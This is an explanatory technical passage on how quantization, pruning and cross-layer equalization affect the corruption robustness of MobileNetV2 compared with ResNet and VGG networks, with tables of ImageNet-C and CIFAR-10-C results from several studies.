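Cross-layer equalization needs neither retraining nor special hardware. It divides a channel's large weights by a positive factor s and multiplies the matching weights in the next layer by s. With ReLU between the layers, the network's output doesn't change, because ReLU(x/s) = ReLU(x)/s. With ReLU6, the cap of six must also be divided by s to keep the output the same.

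All of these tests use clean images. A badly quantized MobileNetV2 fails on every kind of image, so its failure on corrupted ones doesn't show that it is sensitive to corruption.

### Quantized MobileNetV2 on ImageNet-C

Xiao and colleagues quantized MobileNetV2 and three larger networks with quantization-aware training. The table shows results for LSQ, which learns the step sizes along with the weights.

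| Network | Clean, 32-bit | Clean, 8-bit | Clean, 4-bit | Corrupted, 32-bit | Corrupted, 8-bit | Corrupted, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 72.6% | 72.4% | 70.3% | 33.2% | 32.1% | 29.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 71.1% | 71.3% | 70.5% | 32.8% | 31.7% | 31.0% |
| RegNetX-600M | 73.6% | 73.8% | 72.5% | 35.5% | 35.0% | 33.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.5% | 77.0% | 40.4% | 40.1% | 39.5% |

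At 8 bits, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18 each lose about one point on corrupted images. At 4 bits, MobileNetV2 loses 3.3 points, ResNet-18 loses 1.8 and ResNet-50 loses 0.9. MobileNetV2's 4-bit loss is almost exactly what the general line predicts from its drop in clean accuracy. ResNet-50's loss is harder to explain this way, because its clean accuracy rose slightly. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports a similar result for a transformer, DeiT-S, which largely kept its clean accuracy after 4-bit post-training quantization but became less accurate on corrupted images.

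Low precision makes MobileNetV2's predictions less stable, and it affects them more than those of ResNet-18 or ResNet-50. On ImageNet-P's image sequences, MobileNetV2's rate of changed predictions rises from 9.8% at 32 bits to 18.7% at 4 bits. ResNet-18's rate rises from 9.8% to 14.3%, and ResNet-50's from 7.2% to 11.1%.

MobileNetV2 was also the hardest of the four to train at low precision. Twelve of the 48 quantized networks failed to learn, six of them MobileNetV2s. No 2-bit version of MobileNetV2 learned, and DoReFa, a method that limits each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1, failed on it even at 8 bits. The accuracies in the table include only successful training runs.

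### Combining compression methods

Da Silva and colleagues made 15 compressed versions each of MobileNetV2, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 by combining 8-bit quantization, 50% pruning and clustering, which makes the weights share 16 values. They measured each version's mean corruption error (mCE) relative to its uncompressed network, whose mCE is set to 100, so the scores can't be used to compare architectures. On CIFAR-10-C, 31 of the 45 compressed versions (69%) scored 100 or lower, meaning they did at least as well as their uncompressed networks by this measure. The share was also 69% on CIFAR-100-C.

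Most compressed versions had extra training, however, which alone could have improved them. With pruning alone, average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.2% to 88.2%. Simple post-training quantization, which involves no extra training, raised the average mCE to 105.5 on CIFAR-10-C and 109.0 on CIFAR-100-C, where all three networks got worse.

The worst CIFAR-100-C score, 130.1, belongs to a MobileNetV2 trained with quantization-aware training and then converted to 8-bit integers. Its clean accuracy fell from 72% to 54.7%, a 62% increase in error, while its error on corrupted images rose by about 30%. The same method gave ResNet-50 a worse score, 201.7, on CIFAR-10-C. Conversion is the likely cause, because average clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 72.7% before conversion to 58.5% after. Networks that were also pruned did not show a similar drop after conversion. The score of 130.1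 therefore seems to reflect a failed conversion more than a weakness of MobileNetV2.

No MobileNetV2 version is on the study's Pareto frontier for either dataset. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that its compact design limits how much it benefits from compression. But their frontier uses the compression ratio, which measures each network's size relative to its original size. The table gives three of their CIFAR-10 results, with file sizes calculated from the original sizes and the compression ratios.

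| Compressed network | Clean accuracy | mCE (own original = 100) | Compression ratio | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 94.3% | 78.3 | 5.5 | 2.4 MB |
| ResNet-50 | 92.7% | 76.7 | 8.1 | 11.2 MB |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 98.4 | 9.4 | 7.7 MB |

This MobileNetV2 is the smallest of the three and has the highest clean accuracy of any version in the study. It would be on the published frontier if the frontier included clean accuracy, so the frontier must use only mCE and compression ratio. MobileNetV2 is missing because it shrinks by a smaller factor than the others, which doesn't make it a worse choice for a small device.

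### How much a compact network can spare

Diffenderfer and colleagues proposed that pruning preserves robustness only if the original network has enough spare capacity. Their results at 95% sparsity partly support this. The last three columns show the change in CIFAR-10-C accuracy compared with the unpruned network.

| Original network | Weights before pruning | Learning-rate rewinding | Edge-popup | Biprop |
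|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-29 | 4.8 million | +0.9 points | −2.2 points | −0.8 points |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | +1.9 points | −0.3 points | −0.3 points |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | +1.3 points | +2.2 points | 0.0 points |
| Wide ResNet-18 | 44.7 million | +2.5 points | +1.3 points | +1.4 points |

The smallest network gains the least or loses the most with every method, although the larger ones don't improve steadily with size. Diffenderfer and colleagues also cite experiments by Liebenwein and colleagues in which pruning harmed robustness more when the original network was smaller. MobileNetV2 has only 3.5 million parameters on ImageNet, fewer than any network in the table, so it probably has less spare capacity at such extreme sparsity.

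MobileNetV2 still has some spare capacity. When Da Silva and colleagues removed half of its weights, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 72% to 71.3%, and its mCE was 99.9. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 90% to 88.9% and mCE rose to 105.1. Both tasks are easier than ImageNet, and the pruned networks had extra training. Pruning MobileNetV2 in steps on ImageNet and testing each version on ImageNet-C would show more clearly where the spare capacity runs out.

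Eight-bit quantization reduces MobileNetV2's robustness only slightly more than that of larger networks, provided that the method suits depthwise layers. Compact networks tolerate 4-bit quantization less well than larger ones, and a compressed larger network may be the better choice if storage is the main limit. With 4 bits per weight, ResNet-50 would take about 13 MB, slightly less than MobileNetV2 at 32 bits. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the 4-bit ResNet-50 is 6.3 points more accurate than the 32-bit MobileNetV2 on corrupted images. However, it needs nearly fourteen times as many multiply-adds per image, and a processor can run them faster only if it supports 4-bit arithmetic.
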